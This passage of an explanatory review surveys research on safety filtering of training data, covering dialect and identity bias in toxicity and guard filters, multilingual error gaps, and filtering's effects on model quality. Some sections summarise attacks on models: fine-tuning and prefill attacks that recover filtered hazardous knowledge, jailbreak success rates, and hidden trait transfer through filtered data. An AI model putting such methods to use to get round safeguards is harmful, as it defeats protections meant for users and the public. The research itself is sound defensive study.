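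Deas and colleagues compared average scores, in units of standard deviations, and not the share of text that each filter would remove. The loss depends on the threshold as well. Suppose both groups' scores follow a normal curve with the same spread, and one group's average is worse by $d$ standard deviations. A threshold that removes a share $p$ of the better-scoring group then removes

$$p' = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + d\right)$$

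of the other, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an invented gap of half a standard deviation, a harm filter that removes 1% of one group removes 3.4% of the other. A strict quality filter that removes 50% of one group removes 69% of the other. The same difference in scores therefore costs the second group an extra 2.4% of its texts in one case and an extra 19% in the other.

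A more basic problem is that the dialect program was less accurate when it gave texts a higher probability of being African American English. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of the dialect with training in linguistics to check texts from C4. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of texts with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, 30.9% of those between 0.8 and 0.9, and only 23.0% of those above 0.9. Many of the wrongly classified texts were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne, because the program had learned from tweets which words are associated with Black neighbourhoods.

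If the program made similar mistakes in the filter test, at least two thirds of the test's "African American English" texts had no recognisable features of the dialect. Some filters may have correctly given low scores to lists of keywords. The finding that 13 of 16 filters disfavour the dialect is therefore much weaker than it sounds.

The 42% that Dodge and colleagues found for C4 has the same weakness. Most of the documents they assigned to African American English probably had a probability below 0.5, since the variety only had to be the most likely of four, and Deas and colleagues didn't check texts in that range. In the version of C4 without the word list, nearly 15% of the documents classed as African American English also shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. Lyrics often contain listed words, so the removal of explicit songs counts as a loss of dialect in these figures.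 Deas and colleagues found that the list reduced the frequency of every grammatical feature they measured, such as the missing "is" in "he running". The list doesn't include grammatical features, so this suggests that filtering removed some real dialect, but the same features are common in lyrics.

In a second experiment, the same team compared three known sources of African American English: transcripts of spoken dialogue, hip-hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters favoured the transcripts over the other two. A filter that removes a lot of dialect from web pages may therefore remove less of it from conversations, although people typing to a chatbot don't write exactly as they speak.

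### Holding the content constant

Sap and colleagues also analysed 5.4 million tweets from survey participants who had reported their own race, which made the dialect program unnecessary. The classifier trained on the smaller collection gave "offensive" an average probability of 20.0% for African American writers and 13.5% for White writers, a ratio of about 1.5, compared with 2.1 when the program had estimated the dialect. Perspective's toxicity scores correlated with African American English at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled collections, but with African American authorship at only 0.04 in the survey participants' tweets. The bias seems to be weaker in ordinary tweets than in collections full of slurs and insults. However, the survey data don't show how much of the difference is due to dialect rather than topic or swearing.

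To test whether dialect itself affects flagging, researchers need the same content in several dialects. For *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 requests to image generators (2,400 of them harmless) in five varieties of English. The filters they tested read only the text of the request. The table shows results for NSFW-T, a small open transformer classifier, and for OpenAI's moderation model.

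| Variety of English | Harmless requests flagged by NSFW-T | Harmless requests flagged by OpenAI's model | Harmful requests flagged by OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 0.21% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 0.09% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 0.21% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 0.25% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 0.17% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 0.17% | 25.4% |

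NSFW-T falsely flagged African American English twice as often as standard English and Chicano English nearly three times as often, but Jamaican English only half as often. OpenAI's model flagged between two and six of the 2,400 harmless requests in each variety. Its main weakness was missing harmful requests, which it did slightly more often in most of the dialects. Filtering a dataset with it would remove almost no harmless dialect text but would leave somewhat more harmful text in dialect than in standard English.

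Unfamiliar spelling might have caused NSFW-T's false flags, whatever the dialect. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard requests until they were as far from the originals as the dialect versions were. They measured this distance with an embedding model, which turns text into numbers representing its meaning. The typos changed the false-flag rate by less than half a percentage point, compared with 17 points for African American English and 28 for Chicano English.

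They also trained a classifier of the same type on standard English alone and tested it on all five dialects. Its false-flag rates on the dialects differed from its rate on standard English by an average of 11.5 points, though the gap varied a lot between training runs. No annotator had rated any dialect text for this classifier, so biased annotators can't have caused the gap, and the lack of dialect text in its training data was enough to produce it.

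This is the best-controlled of the dialect tests, but a language model wrote the dialect versions and no native speakers checked them. The rewriting may also have changed more than dialect. In one example, an "exhausted" boy became "tired as hell", which adds a mild swear word. The study found almost no difference in harmfulness between the originals and versions translated back into standard English, but this check could miss such changes because translating back may remove the swear word.

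*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during post-training, on paired texts in African American English and mainstream English, some machine-translated and some written by people. On average, the models' scores matched human preferences 4% less often for the African American English texts, and the models frequently scored the mainstream version higher. Reward models don't screen for harm, but the result makes it less likely that dialect gaps come only from differences in content or poor machine translation.

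### Reclaimed slurs and queer writing

Some groups have reclaimed slurs, using among themselves words that are insults when outsiders use them. A filter that sees one message usually can't tell who is speaking. HateCheck, a set of short test sentences, includes harmless cases such as a speaker who is proud of "queer rights". *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that the four models in the original 2021 test judged only about 18% to 40% of the reclaimed slurs correctly. The same models made almost no mistakes on harmless swearing, so rude words alone weren't the problem. In the paper's own tests, the smallest version of Qwen3Guard, released in 2025, still flagged 52% of the reclaimed slurs.

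There is less evidence from outside constructed tests. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes found in 2021 that a widely used toxicity scorer rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The drag queens often used mock insults, which can be a friendly way of coping with hostility. The comparison doesn't show how many tweets a filter would wrongly remove, because white nationalists can score low by putting hateful ideas politely. Stranisci and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Dorn and others in which harm detectors performed worst on texts written by the communities they should protect. In an example from Stranisci and colleagues' own web data, automatic systems flagged a film review that called one character a "drag queen" and used lesbian slang for another, but the annotators would have kept it.

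### Languages other than English

Sabadin and colleagues also tested five open filters on hate-speech cases in eleven languages. Native-speaking experts had written or checked the cases. The harmless cases deliberately resemble hate, for example by quoting a hateful remark to reject it. The hateful cases contain no slurs, swearing or open insults. The table shows results for three of the filters in six of the languages. Qwen3Guard is the eight-billion-parameter version, and PolyGuard is a guard model trained on 17 languages, including all eleven tested.

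| Language | Word list: false flags | Word list: misses | Qwen3Guard: false flags | Qwen3Guard: misses | PolyGuard: false flags | PolyGuard: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% | 60.7% | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 36.5% | 62.9% | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| German | 30.6% | 83.4% | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Polish | 13.6% | 85.0% | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
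| Arabic | 4.3% | 100% | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.0% | 100% | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

The word list flagged English most because it contained more of the English words in the test. Its Hindi entries use the Devanagari script, so it matched nothing in Hindi written with Latin letters, as people often write it online. Judged by false flags alone, the list would seem to treat Hindi best, even though it missed any harmful text written this way.

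For the two guard models, false flags hardly depended on the language, but misses did. Some gap between the best and worst language will appear by chance. If ten languages all had a true error rate of 10% and the test had 100 cases in each, the gap would average 9.2 points. Sabadin and colleagues therefore shuffled the results between languages to estimate the gap that would appear if the filter treated them all equally. Qwen3Guard's gap in false flags was 11.2 points, close to the 11.6 expected by chance. Its gap in misses was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance.

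A developer who screens a multilingual conversation dataset with Qwen3Guard would thus probably not wrongly remove Arabic or Hindi text more often than English text, but would leave in much more hate in those two languages. PolyGuard wrongly flagged Arabic text more often than text in any other language, and it missed hate more often in Arabic than in any language except Hindi.

These tests produce more false flags than ordinary use would, because ordinary messages rarely look so much like hate. They also use the guard models for something other than their main purpose, judging requests to a chatbot. The three authors work for or advise a company that develops detectors based on behaviour rather than vocabulary, so they have an interest in showing that existing filters rely too much on words. But the filters, test cases and code are public, so others can check the results.

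None of the eleven languages is among the least-resourced, where errors are probably worse. Sabadin and colleagues mention a 2026 test on Southeast Asian languages that found the lowest accuracy in Tagalog. The one comparison of non-English dialects, by Kim and colleagues, again found more misses in dialect rather than more false flags. OpenAI's model caught 31.9% of harmful requests in standard German but 24.1% in Bavarian, and 27.7% in standard Arabic but 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. Its false-flag rate didn't differ significantly between the standard form and the dialect in either language.

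Setting a separate threshold for each language would correct some of these differences. In the eleven-language test, an open toxicity classifier typically scored harmless cases at 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a single threshold of 0.5 flagged the typical harmless case in Portuguese but not in French. But a new threshold can't help where a filter barely ranks hateful text above harmless text. Qwen3Guard scored a random hateful case higher than a random harmless one 84% of the time in English, 59% in Arabic and 54% in romanised Hindi, where 50% is chance. Making it stricter in romanised Hindi would catch more hateful text but flag nearly as much additional harmless text.

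## What does filtering do to a model trained on the remaining data?

A model trained on filtered text writes less abuse. It also becomes worse at predicting the kinds of text the filter removed, which can include harmless text about groups or in dialects that filters flag too often. Developers still filter, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists removing "not safe for work" content from the pretraining corpus among its safety measures. To measure the effect of filtering, researchers have to train several models that differ only in their data. This is expensive, so most models in these experiments are small by current standards.

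### Toxic output and perplexity

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) compares four models of 1.4 billion parameters, trained for the same number of steps. One was trained on C4, which had already been filtered with a word list. For the other three, the team also removed every document that Perspective scored above a threshold. Each model generated 25 short continuations for each of the 100,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. The last two columns show the share of prompts for which Perspective scored at least one continuation above 0.5.

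| Perspective threshold | Documents kept | Toxic continuation, harmless prompts | Toxic continuation, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

These rates look high because a prompt counts if even one of its 25 continuations is toxic. If every harmless prompt carried the same risk, the unfiltered model would write a toxic continuation about 2.3% of the time and the most strictly filtered model about 0.7% of the time.

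The same paper tested two methods that leave the training data alone. An output filter lets the model write up to four continuations and returns the first one that a separate classifier scores as very safe, or the least toxic of the four if none qualifies. With the unfiltered model, this cut the rates to 5% for harmless prompts and 31% for toxic ones, lower than the strictest data filter achieved. A method called PPLM, which adjusts the model's internal state while it writes, reduced them to 25% and 76%. Combining the output filter with the strictest data filter gave 1% and 8%. Filtering the output is therefore cheaper and more effective for a developer who runs the model on its own servers, though not for one who publishes the weights.

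Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the data and to score the output, so they also asked people to rate the toxicity of the continuations. Those ratings fell too. But after the strongest interventions, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective still scored as very toxic to be harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30% of the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5. A further drop in the score might therefore have meant only that the model mentioned gay people less.

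The cost of filtering appears in the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts a text. A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Papers often report the exponent, called the loss. Converted to perplexity, the losses that Welbl and colleagues measured are:

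| Model | Least toxic C4 text | Most toxic C4 text | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10.0 | 13.7 | 17.6 |
| Threshold 0.2 | 10.3 | 23.6 | 18.7 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 10.2 | 26.6 | 19.5 |
| Threshold 0.05 | 11.8 | 33.8 | 23.1 |
| No filter, 417 million parameters | 12.8 | 18.4 | 24.3 |

The rise on toxic text is largely intended, since a developer wants the model to assign abuse a low probability. The other columns show the unintended harm. It was small at the two milder thresholds, but the strictest filter made the model about as good overall as an unfiltered one less than a third of its size. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. This filter had removed 78% of the documents, so some of the decline may come from less varied training text. People who read the output noticed little difference in grammar, comprehensibility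 or consistency with the prompt.

### Effects on dialects and identity mentions

Filters over-flag African American English, so a filtered corpus contains even less of it. Welbl and colleagues found that the unfiltered model had a perplexity of about 252 on tweets in the dialect, compared with 118 on White-aligned tweets. Filtering raised the loss on both sets, but more on the African American English tweets. On sentences from Wikipedia, the unfiltered model predicted text about female and male actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on the text about female actors. Among the Wikipedia sentences about ethnic groups, the loss rose most for those about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than those about European Americans.

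In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI model, less toxic. Only one involved training the model on filtered text, by fine-tuning it on online comments that annotators had labelled non-toxic. The other three were an output filter, PPLM, and GeDi, which combines the model's probabilities with those of a smaller model. To control for content, they used tweets in African American English together with White-aligned equivalents.

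The paper's most striking figures come from the methods that steer the output, so they don't measure the effect of filtering training data. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with identity mentions. At its strongest setting, GeDi raised the ratio of perplexity on African American English to perplexity on White-aligned English from about three to almost 400.

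The fine-tuned model showed a milder version of the problem. Crowdworkers compared its continuations of 100 half-tweets with those of the original GPT-2. It was the only one of the four models that they didn't rate as less fluent, but like the others it tended to drift off topic when the prompt was in African American English. Xu, Pathak and colleagues also found that the gap between the dialects widened as they applied a method more strongly, for instance by fine-tuning for longer. Part of the rise in perplexity on all the tweets probably comes from fine-tuning on comments and testing on tweets, and would occur even if the comments weren't filtered.

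Perplexity can also understate the harm. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter lets through at least a share $\epsilon$ of the model's texts, the loss per token on a text of $n$ tokens rises by at most $-\ln(\epsilon)/n$. Suppose a biased filter rejects 99% of texts about female actors. The loss on a text of 100 tokens would rise by no more than 0.046, even though the system would hardly ever write about them. A small gap in loss between groups therefore doesn't rule out bias, although a large gap is evidence of it. The proof covers only output filters, but the team thinks similar caution applies to filtered training data.

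### General performance and recognising abuse

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters to compare ways of choosing pretraining text. For the filtering tests, they used a copy of C4 that had not been filtered with the word list. They fine-tuned every model on the same tasks, so any systematic difference had to come from pretraining. The table shows the average change on question-answering tests unrelated to toxicity. The quality filter keeps text that resembles Wikipedia, books and selected websites.

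| Filter | Text kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 removed | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 removed | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 removed | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 removed | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 removed | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic text removed | 92% | +1.7% |
| Lowest-quality text removed, mild | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest-quality text removed, medium | 73% | +1.2% |
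| Lowest-quality text removed, strict | 46% | +0.7% |

Longpre and colleagues caution that the toxicity filters may have hurt performance simply by leaving less data. Their results suggest that data loss is not the whole explanation, because a quality filter that kept 73% of the text improved the scores, while a toxicity filter that kept 76% lowered them.

This is probably partly because of what the toxicity filter removes. In C4, documents with high toxicity scores were on average 2.5 times as long as the rest, and the quality classifier rated them higher than documents with low toxicity scores. In the Pile, another large corpus, books scored highest for profanity and sexual content but were also among the best-written text. A filter that deletes whole documents can therefore remove a novel because of its love scenes, much as a filter that deletes whole dialogues can remove a conversation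 because of one turn.

The thresholds in this study can't be compared directly with those of Welbl and colleagues, although both studies used Perspective. A threshold of 0.3 kept only 61% of the text in this study, while the stricter threshold of 0.2 kept 85% in theirs. The missing word list must account for some of the difference, and Perspective may also have changed between the two studies.

Filtering also made the models worse at recognising toxic text. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each model to detect toxicity on three labelled datasets. The most heavily filtered models generated the least toxicity but were the worst at detecting it. The best detector on every dataset was the model trained after the least toxic text, rather than the most toxic, had been removed. Welbl and colleagues also found a smaller drop in detection: a toxicity classifier built on the internal state of their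 most strictly filtered model had an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for the unfiltered model. A guard model built on a filtered language model may therefore be less accurate.

### Removing or replacing unsafe dialogue

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) ran the experiment closest to filtering a conversation dataset, in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. They pretrained chatbots with 400 million parameters on Reddit discussions. Each training example was a reply together with the messages before it. In one version of the data, they removed an example if a safety classifier flagged either part, which left 70% of the data. In another, they removed all posts by authors who had more than 12% of their posts flagged, which left 30%.

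In a third version, the team kept half of the flagged examples but replaced the reply with an abrupt change of subject, such as an offer to talk about paddleboarding. It discarded the other half so that such replies wouldn't make up too much of the training data. After pretraining, the team fine-tuned the chatbots on polite conversations written by crowdworkers. The table shows how often an existing classifier flagged the chatbots' replies to Reddit messages. F1 here measures the word overlap between a chatbot's replies and a person's in polite conversation.

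| Pretraining data | Flagged before fine-tuning | F1 before | Flagged after fine-tuning | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 15.9% | 0.153 | not given | not given |
| Frequently flagged authors removed | 11.1% | 0.157 | 6.4% | 0.184 |
| Flagged examples removed | 5.8% | 0.154 | 6.8% | 0.185 |
| Flagged replies replaced | 0.05% | 0.072 | 13.2% | 0.187 |
| Flagged replies replaced, in fine-tuning too | – | – | 0.2% | 0.186 |

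Removing flagged examples cut the flag rate by nearly two thirds with no measurable loss in polite conversation, where perplexity was 17.2, compared with 17.3 without a filter. Removing authors discarded far more data and worked less well, because many people who are usually civil occasionally write an offensive post.

Replacing the replies had a stronger effect but was harder to control. Before fine-tuning, the chatbot changed the subject so often that its F1 halved. Ordinary fine-tuning then removed the benefit, raising the flag rate to 13.2%, higher than for either chatbot trained on filtered data. The rate returned to its low level only when the team also added many replacement replies to the fine-tuning data.

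The team tried replacement again with a model of 2.7 billion parameters and tested it against people who were trying to provoke the chatbot. Human judges considered 55% of the original chatbot's replies acceptable. Fine-tuning with replacement replies raised this to 75.6%, and people found the chatbot about as engaging as before. An output classifier raised it to 87.2%, or to 94.4% when the classifier's training data included such provocations.

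The replacement model changed the subject in 66% of its replies to Reddit messages, but in only 0.2% of its replies in polite conversation. The safety classifier had flagged about half that share of Reddit examples in the pretraining data, so the model probably changed the subject in response to many harmless messages too. Changing the subject is also a poor way to respond to someone in distress, and the team did not study responses to people who express an intent to harm themselves.

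Xu, Ju and colleagues argue that a chatbot that has never seen abuse won't know how to answer it and may copy it, since their models often repeated the user's words. This is plausible, but they didn't run the provocation test on the chatbots trained on filtered data. The closest evidence comes from DialoGPT, whose training data excluded offensive Reddit forums. Judges accepted 53% to 62% of its replies, depending on reply length, compared with 57% for the team's own model trained on Reddit alone. The two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show the effect of filtering. The team also didn't remove whole dialogues, so their experiment doesn't measure what a model loses under a rule like SODA's.

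### Adding toxic text on purpose

If filtering makes a model worse at recognising abuse, leaving abuse in the data might make the model easier to correct later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding toxic text to the training data. They trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%, and they trained two models on each mixture.

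They then applied several methods for reducing toxicity. The most successful was steering, which shifts the model's internal state away from toxicity as it generates text. Perspective scored the output for two sets of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | ToxiGen: clean data | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean data | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan | Perplexity: clean data | Perplexity: 10% 4chan |
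|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 13.5 | 13.7 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 14.6 | 15.0 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 15.0 | 15.3 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 13.9 | 14.2 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 15.2 | 17.3 |
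| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 17.8 | 25.3 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, but with each of the corrections it was less toxic. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, the benefit of steering shrank, though the steered models were still less toxic than the clean one.

The rows overstate the 4chan model's advantage at the stronger settings, because the same amount of steering damaged its general predictions more than the clean model's. Comparing models with similar perplexity is fairer. On the two sets of prompts, the clean model under strong steering scored 19.8 and 13.3, while the 4chan model under medium steering scored 8.2 and 14.3, which is far better on the first set and slightly worse on the second. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the method closest to what most developers do, the gain was only about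 two points.

Li, Chen and colleagues explain the result by how a network stores concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for them overlap. If concept $i$ has the direction $v_i$, a vector of length 1, its entanglement is its greatest overlap with any other concept:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

If toxicity is heavily entangled with something useful, steering the model away from toxicity damages the useful concept too. Researchers trained tiny transformers on artificial sequences and made one type of sequence rare. The rare type was more entangled than the others, and the difference shrank as they added more examples of it.

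In the full-size models, the team tested how well a simple linear classifier could detect toxicity from each attention head, a component that relates words to one another. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher with 4chan data, but the classifier was very accurate on more of the heads, and steering acts only on the heads where it is most accurate. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the team didn't measure entanglement itself in the larger models.

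The experiment also doesn't reproduce what happens when a developer stops filtering. A web filter removes novels, medical pages and pornography as well as abuse, and some of what it removes is harmless text flagged by mistake. The experiment instead added posts from 4chan, which the team treated as almost entirely toxic. The models with 4chan data also trained on more text in total, because the team added the posts to a fixed amount of C4.

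### Removing hazardous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found strong benefits from filtering out a much narrower target, specialised biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They used a public set of exam questions as a harmless stand-in for this knowledge. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens.

The filter started with a list of technical terms that a language model had extracted from about 24,000 scientific documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms passed. In the stricter version, the team removed all the others, 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In the milder version, a transformer classifier rechecked the flagged documents for the last stage of training. It cleared nearly half of them, which reduced the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. The team deliberately preferred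 false flags to misses.

The filtered models did far worse on the hazardous questions. They did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately instead of comparing the options side by side. O'Brien and colleagues saw no overall decline on tests of other subjects and common sense.

The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on the scientific documents that had supplied the list of terms, in two passes totaling 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best available post-training safeguards. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid the post-training safeguards, but it didn't restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

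Filtering gave no protection when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, which the filtered models used as well as an unfiltered model did. A post-training safeguard prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. The tests consisted of multiple-choice questions, which measure factual recall better than practical ability.

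### How can both results be true?

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on knowledge than on propensities. Writing an insult or agreeing to a harmful request takes no rare facts, so a model can do either after training on polite text. A technical fact may appear in only a few documents, and a model that never read them can't easily work it out. They present this as speculation, but their fine-tuning attacks on models from *Safety Pretraining* support it. The models trained on data filtered for generally harmful text were not consistently harder to corrupt than those trained on unfiltered data.

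The two experiments also assume different people are in control. Li, Chen and colleagues measured toxicity after the model's operator had steered it away from toxic output, while O'Brien and colleagues studied an attacker who can change the model freely. Someone who downloads the 4chan model's weights can leave out the steering, and without it that model is more toxic than the clean one. When Li, Chen and colleagues searched for prompts that break a model's safeguards, the attacks succeeded 82% of the time on the 4chan model without steering and 80% on the clean one. With strong steering, the rates were 38.5% and 46%, a difference of 15 prompts out of 200, which could be chance.

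Filtering out knowledge works only if the model can't infer it from the remaining data. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an invented medical world where they could control every fact that a 135-million-parameter model saw. Some texts in this world go from a drug to its effect ("drug B leads to heart failure"), which a patient might need to know. Others go from an effect to a drug that causes it, and only these counted as unsafe, if the effect was harmful.

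A model trained with only the unsafe texts removed refused direct requests, but it gave the harmful information in 30.6% of cases when an attacker supplied the first word of the answer. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the figure was 43.2%. The model had learned which drugs were dangerous from texts about side effects and could reverse the relation. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

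The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* resembles this second approach, since it also removed much of the surrounding science. The resulting loss of ability probably looked small there because biology was a small part of what the tests covered, whereas the invented world contained only drugs and their effects. If so, removing knowledge does little harm when a developer can do without the whole surrounding subject, but does more when users need the same facts for ordinary purposes.

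Li, Tang and colleagues propose keeping the text and labelling it. They split each document into segments of about 100 words and insert a "safe" or "unsafe" label from the smallest Qwen3Guard model after each one. The language model learns to label its own output in the same way and to stop after an "unsafe" label. In the invented world, this cut the two attack figures to 7.6% and 2.2% with no loss of accuracy.

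They also trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Labelling again gave better protection than ordinary training or the *Safety Pretraining* model, which combines filtering with rewriting. But the protection partly depends on the provider's countermeasures. When attackers could fine-tune the model without them, their success rate rose from 7% to 79.5%. The method can also pass on the guard model's mistakes. For example, the guard model often flags reclaimed slurs, so a model trained on its labels could learn to stop in the middle of a harmless sentence.

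*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result for text about AI itself. Adding invented documents in which AI systems behave well improved a model's behaviour more than only filtering out discussion of AI systems that behave badly. The paper's explanation is that the filtered model had seen hardly any examples of how an AI system acts when the stakes are high. It suggests that developers may still need to remove especially harmful examples.

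*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which removes single tokens instead of whole documents, still considers pretraining filters the safer choice for dangerous capabilities as long as post-training safeguards remain weak. The papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. The case for filtering is strongest for specialised facts and weakest for rudeness, hostility and bad requests, which make up most of what harm filters remove from dialogue.

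### Traits that pass through harmless text

A filter that judges content can also fail because harmless content can pass a preference from one model to another. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a "teacher" model was told to love cats and then continued sequences of three-digit numbers. A program discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. A "student" model trained on the remaining answers became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

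The program checked only the format, but a harm classifier would have had nothing to find, because no text in the data referred to cats. If a harmful trait can pass from one model to another in the same way, a developer could correctly screen every turn of a set of machine-written dialogues, and a model fine-tuned on them could still acquire a fault from the model that wrote them.

Nief and colleagues found the effect in more cases than Cloud and colleagues had, but also found it fragile. It depended on LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and trains a small addition to it:

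$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices, $\alpha$ sets the size of the addition, and the rank $r$ limits its complexity. When the team tried to pass on a love of wolves to a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but was 1.0% at rank 2 and 22.0% at rank 256. With full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, the transfer disappeared.

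The student's opening instruction also had to be the same in training and in the test. At rank 32, removing the standard line that tells the model it is Qwen cut the share from 50.4% to 12.9%. The team found no transfer in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues reliably found it in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA explains those results too.

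Nief and colleagues studied preferences for animals, trees and bands, so their results don't show how easily a harmful trait would spread. However, the transfer was strongest when the student was trained with LoRA and given the same opening instruction in training and in use, and both practices are common among chatbot developers. Schrodi and colleagues eliminated the transfer by ignoring the tokens on which teacher and student would have made different predictions. Finding those tokens requires access to both models, and a developer who downloads a finished dialogue dataset may not have the teacher model that wrote it.

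## Which changes make filtering more accurate or less biased?

Some changes make a filter's decisions more accurate or less biased. Developers can also limit the damage from a filter's mistakes without improving the filter, either by removing less text for each flag or by keeping the flagged text and marking or rewriting it. Researchers have tested most of these ideas on web pages and social media posts, so their value for chatbot dialogues is partly a guess.

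### Removing less than the whole dialogue

The simplest alternative to discarding a dialogue is to cut it just before the first flagged turn, so that the remaining turns still follow from one another. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes a similar rule for volunteer-written conversations, which branch because several people could answer the same message. Removing a message that fails moderation also removes the replies below it, including ones that would be acceptable alone, but the messages above it can stay.

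If a filter wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless turns and its errors are independent, cutting removes on average this share of a harmless dialogue of $n$ turns:

$$1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(1-f)^k$$

At a false-flag rate of 0.5%, cutting each dialogue from the first flagged turn onward removes 2.2% of the turns in harmless eight-turn dialogues and 5.1% in twenty-turn ones. Discarding whole dialogues removes 3.9% and 9.5%, so cutting saves nearly half of the harmless turns that would otherwise be lost. Cutting still removes good replies to bad requests, such as refusals, because they follow the flagged request.

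Masking solves that problem by leaving the flagged turn in the dialogue but out of the training loss, the quantity that training reduces. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), a study of chatbots that play a persona, uses masking for a different purpose. It calculates the loss only on the last turn of each dialogue:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j \in Y} \log p(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

Here $x_j$ is a token, $x_{<j}$ is everything before it, and $Y$ is the set of tokens in the last turn. The model reads the earlier turns but doesn't learn to write them. A developer could instead define $Y$ as every token outside the flagged turns. The model would then learn to write a refusal after a harmful request without learning to write the request.

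With masking, a false flag removes the training signal from one turn instead of the whole dialogue. If the developer trains only on the chatbot's replies, a false flag on a user's message removes no training signal.

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tested masking on toxic Reddit text. They took OLMo 1B, an open model trained on the filtered Dolma corpus, and repeated the last four billion tokens of its training, with about 5% of the text now coming from Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. In the masked version, the model received every sentence as input, but the loss excluded those with a toxicity score above 0.0001. Another version penalised the model for giving a high probability to sentences that scored above 0.99.

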